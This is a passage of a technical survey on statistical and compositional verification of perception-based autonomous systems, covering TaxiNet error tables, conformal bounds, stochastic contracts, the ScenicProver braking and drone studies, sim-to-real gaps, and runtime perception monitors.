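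Finer zones need more data, because each zone needs its own row of counts. The heading table already has a gap, because none of the 2,101 images with a heading to the left led to a report of "right". The model therefore gives this error a probability of zero. The error would be serious, since the controller could then steer further left and exceed 35 degrees. If the images are independent samples, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. The confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty, because the researchers left out transitions they had not observed.

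For rare events, Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* suggests stratified sampling, which means collecting a chosen number of images from each group instead of waiting for rare cases. This suits an error table because the engineer divides each row by its own total, so extra images of aircraft near the edge make that row more precise without distorting the others. The mix of images within a row still has to match the mix in operation. If half the extra images show wet asphalt and the taxiway is seldom wet, the engineer has to give those images less weight.

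### When errors persist

A Markov chain built from an error table draws a new error at every step, so after the network misreads one image, its chance of misreading the next is the same as for any other image from that state. On a real taxiway, low sun or a skid mark can affect many images in a row.

In the two-state example, suppose the surroundings stay the same throughout a run. In 10% of surroundings, the network misreads both states every time. In another 10%, it misreads only the edge, and in the remaining 80% it is always right. The testers would record the same table as before. But in the first 10% of surroundings, the aircraft now leaves the taxiway in its second step, and in all others it never leaves the centre.

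| Steps | Failure probability, independent errors | Failure probability, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 10% |
| 20 | 30% | 10% |

Assuming that errors are independent underestimates the risk of a short run and overestimates that of a long one. The risk can also be zero. If the network never misreads both the centre and the edge in the same surroundings, the aircraft at worst swings between the two and always recovers. The table alone cannot distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, an engineer has to record whole runs in order and measure how often one error follows another.

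The same problem affects a safeguard in the TaxiNet study. Rules extracted from the network's inner layers identify images on which it is likely to be wrong. When an image fails this check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it hands over to the pilot. In the data, 82.1% of images passed. If failures are independent, three in a row occur in 0.6% of cases, which fits the study's finding that handovers are very rare. If one patch of glare spoils all three images, the figure could be as high as 17.9%.

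### Bright and dark taxiways

One remedy is to model the cause of the persistent errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and builds a separate error table for each. The network predicted the correct heading zone for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. For dark images of an aircraft that was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network predicted "turned to one side" more often (621 images) than it made the correct prediction (499 images).

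These tables also count distance and heading together, so the model no longer treats the two errors as independent. The light stays the same for 20 steps at a time. The table gives the failure probability over 40 steps when the aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%. The last row uses a single table for all images, which amounts to choosing the light at random at each step.

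| Light | Probability of leaving the centre line too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images in one table | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the correct value for a dark one. The calculation also gives no sign that conditions have changed since testing. A team with only bright images would have computed 3.0% for a system that fails in more than half of all runs in the dark.

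The second case study used a model racing car with a laser scanner, and divided the track into segments rather than the images by light. The car failed in 6.9% of cases over four right-hand bends and in 33.8% over four left-hand bends. An engineer might accept this car for a clockwise track but not an anticlockwise one.

Splitting the data helps only with conditions that somebody has thought of and collected images for. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* explicitly assumes that the test images are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and calls the result an average-case analysis. Pasareanu answers doubts about the data by saying that a system should be safe at least in the average case. This is a fair argument for using the method to reject a design but a much weaker one for using it to approve a design, because a low failure probability may only mean that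 the difficult conditions were missing from the data.

### The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe

The same research group developed a worst-case method for TaxiNet that needs no images at all. In *Assumption Generation*, Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the camera and the network out of the model and compute which estimates the rest of the system can tolerate:

1. Check the controller and the aircraft with perfect perception, and correct any faults.
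2. Allow the network to report any zone in any state, and mark the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
3. Work backwards from these states to find every estimate that leads to one of them before the network can report again.
4. Forbid those estimates. The sequences that remain form the assumption.

This is called the weakest assumption because it rules out only perception components that fail to keep the modelled aircraft safe. Every component that satisfies it keeps the aircraft safe. Like a mined assumption, it becomes the perception component's guarantee.

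In the three-zone version, an aircraft that is more than 2.7 metres right of the line and turned more than 11.66 degrees to the right has to steer left at once. The rule allows the network to report wrongly either that the aircraft is in the middle zone or that it is pointing straight ahead, because the controller steers left in either case. If the network makes both errors, the controller carries straight on and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Testers can check such a rule on single images with a known true position. The industrial partner used the rules to help work out requirements for the network.

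The assumptions are small. With 101 distance zones, the assumption had 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model of the controller and the aircraft. The computation took 82 seconds.

Nobody can prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, for the reasons given in the second section, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose to check it during operation. The true position is unknown at that point, so they compute a second assumption that refers only to the estimates. In the three-zone model, the monitor that checks this second assumption works by dead reckoning. It starts from the known initial position, tracks the commands that result from each estimate, and stops the aircraft when the next command would cause a failure.

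With the paper's error rates, the monitor would stop the aircraft within three moves in about 15% of runs. Within the model, those are exactly the runs that would otherwise have ended in a failure, so the monitor prevents every failure and makes no unnecessary stops. As runs get longer, the probability of a stop approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft's motion. If a gust pushes the aircraft sideways, the monitor goes on calculating from the wrong position.

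| | Error table | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the network | Thousands of labelled images | None |
| Result | How likely this network is to cause a failure | Which estimates any network must avoid |
| When the light changes | The probability may be badly wrong | The assumption still applies, but the network may violate it more often |
| Missing | A guarantee for any single run | How often a real network violates the assumption |

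The two methods work well together. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the error table to compute how often their monitor would stop the aircraft, which they could not have learned from the worst-case analysis alone.

### Conformal prediction

An engineer can also use measured errors to compute an error bound that holds with a stated probability, then use that bound in an ordinary worst-case proof. Conformal prediction is a simple way to compute the bound. It requires no knowledge of the network and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

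Suppose a team has recorded the largest perception error in each of 19 runs and is about to record another run under the same conditions. If all 20 runs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new run is equally likely to take any place in a ranking by error. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest error, so the largest of the 19 recorded errors is an upper bound on the new run's error with a probability of at least 95%.

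With n recorded runs and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 runs and δ = 5%, k is 95, so the team can disregard the four largest errors. If k is greater than n, there are too few runs to give any bound, so a team that wants δ = 0.1% needs at least 999 runs.

Conformal prediction treats each whole run as one sample, so the errors within a run may persist in any way without affecting the result. This is an important advantage over the Markov chain. A chain can produce a failure probability of one in a million from a few thousand images, but only by multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Conformal prediction doesn't multiply probabilities in this way, so it needs many runs to establish a small probability.

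Like a detection rate, the coverage percentage is an average over all conditions in the data. If a tenth of runs are wet, a bound with 95% coverage can still fail in half of the wet ones. Exchangeability also fails when conditions change, so a bound computed from summer recordings has no guaranteed coverage in winter. A new controller can also break exchangeability by taking the vehicle into states it seldom visited before.

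### Bounds that depend on the state

A single error bound for all states must be as large as the largest error in any state. In the toy lane-keeping example from the first section, an offset x and an error w lead to a new offset of (x − w)/2. Suppose that errors can reach 0.9 metres when the car is more than half a metre from the lane centre, but only 0.3 metres when it is closer. With a single bound of 0.9 metres, a car that starts at an offset of 0.5 metres may drift to 0.7, then 0.8, and eventually close to 0.9. With separate bounds, its offset is at most (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4 metres after one step, so the smaller bound continues to apply and the car never drifts more than half a metre from the centre.

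*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* introduced conformal bounds that depend on the system's state in February 2025. They are more natural than the earlier time-dependent bounds, because two cars can be in very different places after the same number of seconds. The test case was the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. The new bounds gave tighter safety guarantees than the best earlier method.

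Its successor, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, explains that tight bounds matter in a closed loop because errors accumulate from step to step. A bound that is slightly too large at each step can make the set of reachable states far too large by the end.

Separate bounds are useful only if they all hold in the same run. With two regions, a team can compute each bound to hold in at least 97.5% of runs. Each bound then fails in at most 2.5% of runs, so both hold in at least 95%. With ten regions, each bound would have to hold in 99.5% of runs, which takes at least 199 recorded runs instead of the 19 needed for a single 95% bound. The team also has to choose the regions with one set of runs and compute the final bounds with another. If it uses the same runs for both, it will tend to choose regions where the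 recorded errors happen to be small, and the stated probability will no longer be correct.

### Stochastic contracts

Under a stochastic contract, the component satisfies the guarantee with probability at least p whenever the assumption holds. A conformal bound fits this form directly. The assumption must then describe the conditions in which the team recorded the data, since the data don't support p outside them.

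The contract must also state what the probability refers to. The braking car from the third section receives 36,000 estimates an hour. If each estimate has a 99.9% probability of being within its bound, about 36 estimates an hour are outside it. If the 99.9% refers to a whole hour of driving, only one hour in a thousand contains any estimate outside the bound.

Contracts for successive stretches of a journey can also be combined. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification* describes each stretch by a condition on where the aircraft probably is at the start, a condition on where it probably is at the end if it has not failed, and a limit ε on the probability of failure. If the same condition holds at the start and the end, it works like an invariant, but for probabilities instead of states. When it holds for every type of stretch, the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 −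 (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever the order of bright and dark stretches. With a limit of 1% per stretch, the probability of failure over ten stretches is at most 9.6%.

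## Testing components and combining their contracts

A stochastic contract contains a probability, and for a learned component that probability usually has to come from tests. Engineers of conventional safety-critical software can sometimes argue that a program may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone can argue this for a learned model, because its failures are too easy to find. Testers therefore have to estimate how often the component fails and state how certain they are of that estimate.

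### What clean test runs support

Suppose a component satisfies its contract in a fraction p of all runs, and testers sample n runs independently. The probability that all n runs are clean is pⁿ. At confidence c, the testers can rule out every p for which this probability is below 1 − c. That leaves a lower bound:

p ≥ (1 − c)^(1/n)

With 10,000 clean runs and 99.9% confidence, the bound is 0.001^(1/10,000), or 99.93%, so the component may still fail in up to about 7 runs out of 10,000. To show with the same confidence that violations occur in fewer than one run in a million, testers need about 6.9 million clean runs. At 7 seconds per run, which is typical of the braking study described below, those runs would take about a year and a half of continuous simulation.

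If some runs violate the contract, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which follows the same reasoning. It rules out every p for which the observed number of violations or fewer would have probability below 1 − c.

| Runs | Violations | Lower bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 93.3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 99.31% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 99.93% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99.91% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.76% |
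| 6.9 million | 0 | 99.9999% |

The 99.9% confidence describes how reliable the method is, not how reliable the car is. If many teams computed bounds this way, at least 99.9% of the bounds would be true. This holds only if each team fixes the number of runs in advance. A team that recomputes the bound after every run and stops when it likes the result will be wrong more often than it claims.

Clean runs in which the contract's assumption is false provide no evidence about the component. If a contract assumes dry weather and 9,000 of 10,000 clean runs took place in rain, the 1,000 dry runs support a bound of 99.31% instead of 99.93%. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) lists as an open question whether testing methods for simple properties can be extended soundly to contracts.

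### Frames, runs and journeys

The formula requires independent samples, so testers have to count drives instead of video frames. Suppose a team records 50 drives of 20 seconds each, at ten frames a second, and finds no error in any of the 10,000 frames. Counting frames gives a bound of 99.93% per frame, but the team has only 50 independent samples, which support a bound of 87% per drive.

Even a valid failure rate per frame would not be enough for a journey, because a rate of 0.07% still allows about 25 bad frames per hour of driving.

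Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, recommend first choosing the unit, which can be a probability of failure per scenario or per trip, or a failure rate per mile. This choice determines which data testers should collect and which assumptions they have to justify. The paper defines the probability of failure per scenario as the share of scenarios in which the car fails, weighted by how often each scenario occurs in operation (the operational profile).

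Like the detection rates in the third section, a measured failure rate applies only to the mix of situations tested, so a team that tests only in heavy rain may greatly overestimate the car's overall rate.

Many companies test difficult scenarios because they expect to find more faults there. Zhao and colleagues caution that finding more faults doesn't always make a car much safer. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once every 5,000 years on average. Fixing many such faults may help less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years. In their models, neither testing selected scenarios nor driving ordinary miles was always better.

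To get from a guarantee about a scenario to one about whole journeys, the team also has to know how often the scenario occurs. If each car in a fleet of 100,000 makes ten emergency stops a year, and each stop succeeds with a probability of at least 99.93%, the fleet could still have almost 700 failed stops a year.

### Rules for combining evidence

Not every part of a system needs this much testing. An engineer may be able to prove that the controller's code is correct, and may accept a supplier's figures for the brakes. Vin and colleagues' tool, ScenicProver, combines such evidence. It represents each piece of evidence by a lower bound p on the probability that a contract holds and a confidence c in that bound. It computes p for tests with the Clopper–Pearson method and sets p to 100% for a proof that Lean accepts. The engineer enters both numbers for an assumption.

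The tool then computes p and c for the combined contract. In the table, q is the share of runs in which the first contract's assumption holds.

| Operation | Result | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | A weaker contract on the same part | p₁ | c₁ |
| Composition | One contract for two connected parts | p₁ + p₂ − 1 | c₁ × c₂ |
| Strong merge | Both guarantees, when both assumptions hold | p₁ + p₂ − 1 | c₁ × c₂ |
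| Weak merge | At least one guarantee, when at least one assumption holds | q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂ | c₁ × c₂ |

Suppose the perception component violates its contract in at most 2% of runs and the brakes violate theirs in at most 1%. In the worst case, these are all different runs, so at least one contract is violated in at most 3% of runs and both hold in at least 97%. In general, if the two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, whether or not the failures are independent.

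The rule for confidence does require independence, so Vin and colleagues assume that all evidence is independent. Two bounds with 99.9% confidence each are then both true with 99.8% confidence. Dropping the assumption changes little, because the confidence would still be at least c₁ + c₂ − 1, which is also 99.8%.

More importantly, both probabilities must refer to the same distribution of runs. If a supplier measured the brakes on a dry test track, its 99% may not apply to a simulation that includes wet roads, and the formula would then produce a meaningless number.

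Weak merge, which Vin and colleagues introduced, is useful when two contracts have the same guarantee under different conditions. If the guarantees differ, the engineer does not know which of them holds. Suppose an engineer can prove that an estimator is accurate in dry weather, which makes up 40% of runs, and tests show that it is accurate in at least 98% of the other runs. The merged contract then guarantees accuracy in at least 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 98% = 98.8% of all runs.

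This also saves simulation time. ScenicProver generates a scene, and if the proof covers the scene's weather, it counts the run as passing without simulating it. The shortcut works only if the initial scene determines which contract applies. If that depends on what another driver does later, ScenicProver has to run the simulation.

Splitting a system into parts does not by itself give a stronger guarantee. If testers run each of three parts n times without a violation, the upper bounds on the parts' failure rates add up to three times the bound from n clean runs of the whole system. To show a total rate below one in a million, they would need about 21 million clean runs of each part. Splitting the system is worthwhile when engineers can prove something about some of the parts, test them more easily than the whole system, or reuse the evidence after changing another part.

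### Computing contracts with Pacti

ScenicProver uses Pacti (*Pacti*, 2023) for much of the contract algebra. Pacti works with contracts whose assumptions and guarantees are linear inequalities (*Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, 2024).

Suppose an estimator's output z is within 2 metres of the true distance d, and a smoothing filter's output y is within 1 metre of z. Pacti can combine these contracts into one that guarantees y is within 3 metres of d. The combined contract does not mention z, because no other part of the system uses it. *Pacti* explains that other tools do not require contracts to mention only the variables at a component's interface, which limits how well those tools scale.

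Pacti can also calculate what a missing part has to provide, an operation called the quotient. If the system needs a distance estimate accurate to within 7 metres and the filter adds an error of up to 1 metre, the estimator has to be accurate to within 6 metres. For a large system with many such limits, the quotient automates part of the derivation described in the third section.

Linear inequalities cannot express a braking distance that grows with the square of the speed, so some refinements still need a proof in a tool such as Lean.

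### The emergency-braking study

The contract in the main case study requires a car to stay at least 5 metres from the vehicle ahead. Both vehicles drive at no more than 5.4 metres per second, or about 19 km/h. The car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings.

Vin and colleagues assume that the manufacturers guarantee two of the sensors. The radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser is equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, the median of the three readings must also be accurate to 0.1 metres, however wrong the camera's reading is, because the median of three numbers always lies between any two of them.

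This proof covers about 35% of the scenes, so ScenicProver uses its whole testing budget on the other 65%. The researchers also proved in Lean that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short. They assumed that the speedometer is exact, and that full braking slows the car as expected in at least 99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence.

The table compares this with an analysis that ignores the sensor guarantees. Each used eight hours of simulation.

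| | Tests in all scenes | Tests only where the proof does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Valid simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Additional scenes that the proof covers | 0 | 1,876 |
| Runs with a perception error above 0.1 m | 220 | 197 |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Assumed lower bound for the brakes | 99% | 99% |
| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from the composition rule, since 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%. The confidence is 99.8%. Vin and colleagues report that their method reached a better bound in 15 minutes than the other analysis did in eight hours.

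The other analysis tests the perception contract in all scenes and then combines the result with the same assumed 99% for the brakes, so their description of it as testing the system as a monolith is not quite accurate. A direct test of the whole car would count as failures only the runs in which it came within 5 metres of the vehicle ahead. The result could well be better than 91.55%, because a distance error slightly above 0.1 metres would not necessarily bring the car too close.

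The improvement of three percentage points is also larger than the method can explain. Counting the guaranteed scenes as clean adds data but does not change how often perception fails. If the simulated radar and laser always meet their guarantees, both analyses measure the same failure rate. Yet perception failed in 6.1% of runs in the first analysis and 3.6% in the second.

Based on the second analysis, the first should have had about 128 violations instead of 220, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the two sets of simulations differed, or the simulated sensors sometimes broke their guarantees. With 128 violations, the bound for the whole car would have been about 94.4%, and the new method's advantage would have shrunk to about 0.2 percentage points.

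### What 94.59% is worth

A bound of 94.59% still allows the car to get too close in 1 run out of 18. More testing would not help much, because perception was accurate in only 96.4% of the runs in the second analysis. At that rate, even unlimited testing would raise the bound for the whole car only to about 95.4%. A perfect perception component would raise it to 99%, the limit set by the assumption about the brakes. These figures fall far short of the top-level requirement that an automotive engineer gave Habibullah and colleagues, which was at most one collision in a billion hours.

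The true risk could be much lower than the bound, because ScenicProver has to treat every contract violation as a possible failure of the car, including the harmless ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems* points out that contract-based methods cannot quantify a system's safety when a component violates its contract. An error table like the one for TaxiNet can account for the consequences of each error, although it has other weaknesses.

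The study also contains no learned component. The simulated sensors add an error to the true distance, and the camera's error is a small amount of normally distributed noise. A neural network processing real camera images may be wrong for many frames in a row because of glare or an unusual vehicle. The study therefore shows how to combine evidence but provides little information about how well a real perception component would perform.

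Vin and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified their case studies to illustrate the tool's features, and leave a larger industrial study for later. They also argue that evidence weaker than a proof can be useful, and that certification in civil aviation already relies on it. ScenicProver lists the tests, proofs and assumptions behind each result, so a reader can see that the 99% for the brakes is an assumption. (A later section covers what a supplier's guarantee is worth legally.)

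This record matters because a single percentage does not show what kind of evidence supports it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that different forms of evidence should remain distinguishable, and describes combining them into a claim about a whole system as an open research problem. Vin and colleagues plan to add methods for analysing neural networks, derive contracts from top-level requirements, automate more of the contract operations and apply the tool to a real system.

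### A drone, and proofs drafted by an AI tool

A revised version of the study adds an inspection drone that must stay more than 1 metre from a wall and the floor. The drone estimates its position by satellite navigation and, separately, from camera images and motion sensors. It uses whichever estimate puts it closer to the obstacle. The researchers assume that both estimates are accurate to 0.3 metres when satellite reception is good and the wind is light. A proof shows that the drone meets its contract under these conditions if the wind also stays within the limits for its motors and controls.

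The drone study compares the method with direct testing of the whole drone. Eight hours of direct simulation produced 1,752 runs without a violation, which gives a bound of 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. With the proof, the researchers simulated 1,738 runs under the remaining conditions, again without a violation, and counted another 1,980 scenes as violation-free without simulating them. This raised the bound to 99.81%, which halves the permitted failure rate. The whole improvement comes from the scenes that did not need simulation, so the drone study is better evidence for the method than the braking study.

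Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes, whereas the handwritten proofs for the similarly complex braking system took a long time. ScenicProver uses the contracts to generate the statements to be proved. Lean then checks the proofs and rejects any that contain mistakes, so engineers do not have to trust the AI tool. They still have to check that the contracts describe the real drone, because Lean cannot verify, for example, that the drone's satellite receiver is accurate to 0.3 metres.

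Larger systems may be harder for AI tools. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu et al. (2026) tested language models on programs made of several interdependent functions. When the functions formed a chain, the best model produced a verified program in only 2% of cases, with eight attempts at each. Newer models may do better. Xu et al. identified fragile specifications as one of the problems, which ScenicProver partly avoids because the statements come from the engineer's contracts.

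### From the simulator to the road

All the bounds ScenicProver computes from tests apply only to the simulated system. Vin and colleagues say so in a footnote and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. This gap can be much larger than the statistical uncertainty. Suppose 99.81% of simulated runs are safe, but 1 in 15 of those safe runs would be unsafe in the real world. Then we can guarantee only that about 93% of real runs are safe, and another million simulated runs would not improve this figure.

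Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the gap between simulation and reality with a real car on a test track in California. They scanned the track to build a detailed virtual copy, and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates. The simulations varied when the pedestrian started walking, how far they went before hesitating and how long they paused. The researchers then repeated selected safe and unsafe cases on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

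Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The track tests also confirmed 93.3% of the cases that were safe in simulation. Simulation was therefore a good way to find dangerous situations, but it missed some. These percentages come from selected cases of a single scenario, so they cannot be used to correct simulated results in general.

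Zhao and colleagues propose judging a simulator by how well it reproduces the risk on the road, which matters more for a safety claim than how realistic its images look. Simulating events that were also recorded in real driving can help correct the simulator's estimates. Suppose the average distance to the nearest vehicle is 6.0 metres over many simulated events. For the events that were also recorded on the road, the average is 6.2 metres in simulation and 5.9 metres in reality. The simulator overestimates the distance by 0.3 metres on these events, and subtracting this error from the overall average gives a corrected estimate of 5.7 metres.

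*Sim2Val* (2025) used this kind of correction for driving at intersections. With 138 pairs of real and simulated events, it estimated the average nearest distance as precisely as 807 real events would have without simulation. The method worked well because the simulated and real results were almost perfectly correlated. The method is harder to apply to collisions, because a set of pairs with no collisions contains no information on whether the simulator predicts them.

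Engineers can also try to bound the gap between a simulator and the real system. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes such a bound for every state and command, with a stated confidence. If a simulated run's safety margin is larger than the gap accumulated over the run, the real system would also be safe. This resembles the set-valued abstractions in the fourth section, but it covers how the system moves, while the main difficulty with perception is how the world looks to the camera.

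*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a method that trains a controller in simulation but bases the safety guarantee only on tests in the real environment. A poor simulator increases the number of real tests but can't invalidate the guarantee. The team can also check the bound at any time and stop testing early without losing confidence. However, real tests are slow and can be dangerous, and nobody could carry out 6.9 million real emergency stops to show a failure rate below one in a million.

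Many studies combine a statistical bound from simulation with a smaller number of real trials. Successful trials make the bound more believable, but they don't establish that it holds for the real system. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) tested controllers for a cart that balances a pole and for a small drone. Both worked reliably on real hardware, even under severe disturbances, but the paper leaves a closer link between the simulated bounds and real-world guarantees to future work.

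The same problem arises when a system moves from one real place to another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each probability in an error table with an interval and computes the worst-case failure probability over these intervals. It then uses data from the new place to estimate the probability that the error rates there lie within the intervals. The result is two probabilities, for example a 90% probability that the error rates lie within the intervals and, if they do, a failure probability of at most 2%.

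The second dataset has to be large enough to tell whether the network's true error rate lies within the range the model allows. Suppose that range is 16% to 24%, and the network misreads 10 of 50 images from a new airport. The measured rate of 20% is in the middle of the range, but with so few images, the probability that the true rate lies within it is only about one half. If the network misreads 200 of 1,000 images, that probability is over 99%. Peper and colleagues tested their method on an artificial example and on the simulated mountain car, where it reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

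## Checking the contract in operation and after retraining

Tests show how a component behaved in the conditions the team tried. On the road, its contract can fail to protect the car in two ways. The assumption can become false. For example, a camera contract that assumes clear air guarantees nothing once the car enters fog. The component can also break its guarantee while the assumption holds, since tests can only put a bound on how often this happens. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, programs that look for both kinds of failure while the system operates.

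A guarantee is harder to check on the road than in a test. Testers compare each estimate with a separately measured true distance, but a car in traffic relies on the estimator because it has no such measurement.

### Monitoring assumptions and guarantees

| Monitor | What it checks | When it raises an alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedometer, rain sensor | Assumption | A reading lies outside the contract's range | Conditions that no sensor measures |
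| Image statistics | Assumption | Brightness or noise differs from the training images | Unfamiliar objects in ordinary light |
| Second sensor | Guarantee | Two readings differ by more than their contracts allow | Errors that both sensors share |
| Physical plausibility | Guarantee | Estimates change faster than objects can move | Constant errors |

The limits for the last two monitors follow from the contracts. If a camera measures distance to within 2 metres and a laser scanner to within 0.1 metres, their readings can differ by at most 2.1 metres. A larger difference proves that at least one sensor has violated its contract, but it doesn't show which one.

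Suppose the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s and receives a distance estimate every 0.1 seconds. The true distance falls by 2 metres between estimates. If each estimate may be wrong by up to 2 metres, the change between estimates can differ from the true change by up to 4 metres. A plausibility check therefore requires each estimate to be no more than 6 metres below the previous one and no more than 2 metres above it. An estimator that always reads 20 metres too high passes this check, because its estimates also fall by 2 metres each time.

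A system needs both types of monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that unfamiliar images are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe. A fog alarm means that nobody has shown the network's estimates to be reliable in fog, though they may still be correct. On a clear day the same monitor raises no alarm, even if the network overlooks a white lorry. The perception monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* therefore assumes that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves its operating conditions.

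### Tracing a failure to a component

Contracts can also help engineers find out which part of a system caused a crash. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, tried this on a simulated motorway with InterFuser, an off-the-shelf AI driving agent. They wrote contracts for several levels of the system:

- The whole system: the car never hits a vehicle in front of it.
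- The car's software: it brakes whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead is no more than the braking distance plus 1 metre.
- Perception: it estimates distances to within 2 metres and places each vehicle in the correct lane.
- Control: it brakes whenever the estimates indicate danger.

Further contracts describe the physics and the other traffic. A model checker proved that the contracts on each level together imply the contract above them. If the car's software breaks its contract in a simulation, at least one of its parts must have broken its own, and that part may be the cause. If a part breaks its contract but the software as a whole does not, either the fault did no harm this time or the part's contract is too strict. If the upper contract fails while all the contracts below it hold, the mistake is in the contracts or in their translation to the simulator.

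The researchers simulated 144 traffic scenarios in two kinds of weather, and 62 of the 288 runs ended in a crash. In three of these crashes, none of the software's contracts had failed. Another car had hit the test car from behind and dragged it along, which the crash contract wrongly classified as a frontal collision.

To find the causes, Goyal and colleagues looked only at the unbroken period of danger just before each crash. The car's software broke its contract during this period in 57 cases. Perception and control both failed in 51 of them, perception alone in 5 and control alone in 1, so the method seldom identified a single component at fault. But it did show that better perception might not have been enough. The control contract refers to the car's own estimates, and in 52 crashes the car failed to brake for a danger that was present in those estimates.

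The researchers then split control into a planner, which computes how far the car can safely drive, and a decision component, which applies the brakes. Both failed in 41 of the 52 cases, the planner alone in 8 and the decision component alone in 3. The planner often failed when another vehicle was only partly in the car's lane.

These monitors would make poor alarms on the road. Perception broke its contract at some point in 169 runs, at least 107 of which ended without a crash. The alarms would also have come late. In 61 of the 62 crashes, the car never had enough room to stop during the final period of danger. The perception check also uses the true positions of the other vehicles, which are available only in simulation. A real car could in principle check the control contract, since it has access to its own estimates, speed and brake commands.

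### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A perception contract gives the set M(x) of permitted estimates for each true state x, but a car in operation knows the estimate y and not x. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse. The preimage of an estimate is the set of all states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

In practice, they learn this set directly from data:

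1. Drive in simulation for three hours under 20 weather conditions, and collect 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates.
2. Train a Bayesian neural network to predict the state from the estimate. The weights of such a network are random, so repeated queries give different answers.
3. In operation, query the network many times for each new estimate, and treat the answers as the set of possible states.
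4. Choose the riskiest of these states that lies in the invariant R, and give the controller the measurement that a perfect sensor would report there.

Suppose the braking car is set to brake at 35 metres. It receives an estimate of 40 metres, but the true distance could be anywhere from 33 to 42 metres. The car acts on the shortest possible distance, 33 metres, and brakes.

Miao and colleagues prove that this correction keeps the system in R under two main conditions. The inferred set must always contain the true state, and a command safe in one state must also be safe in every less risky state. The second condition is reasonable for distances, because braking hard enough at 33 metres is also hard enough at 40.

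Lane keeping is harder because a lane has two edges. In the toy example from the first section, with errors of up to 1 metre, an estimate of zero means the true offset could be anywhere from −1 to 1 metre. If the correction picks 1 metre as the riskiest state, the controller moves the car half a metre towards the negative side. A car whose true offset is −1 metre then ends up at −1.5 metres, outside R. Without the correction, it would have stayed at −1 metre. A risk score based only on distance from the lane centre therefore does not satisfy the condition when the set covers both edges.

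The experiments used a simulated cruise control that also keeps the car in its lane. Three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios, all of which were safe when the controller received the true positions. With camera-based perception, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, and the other 45, in fog and rain, ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and kept the nine safe. Those 33 runs took 1.0% to 5.2% longer than with perfect perception (2.8% on average).

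Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 failures to lapses in conformance, which they found in the logs. But the failures also depended strongly on the controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios that the correction made safe |
|---|---|
| Simplified kinematic controller | 15 of 15 |
| Modified Stanley controller | 12 of 15 |
| Modified pure-pursuit controller | 6 of 15 |

All three controllers used the same learned model of the possible states. Either some controllers steered the car into states where that model was worse, or some were less affected by its errors. A team that adopts the method should therefore test it with the controller they plan to use.

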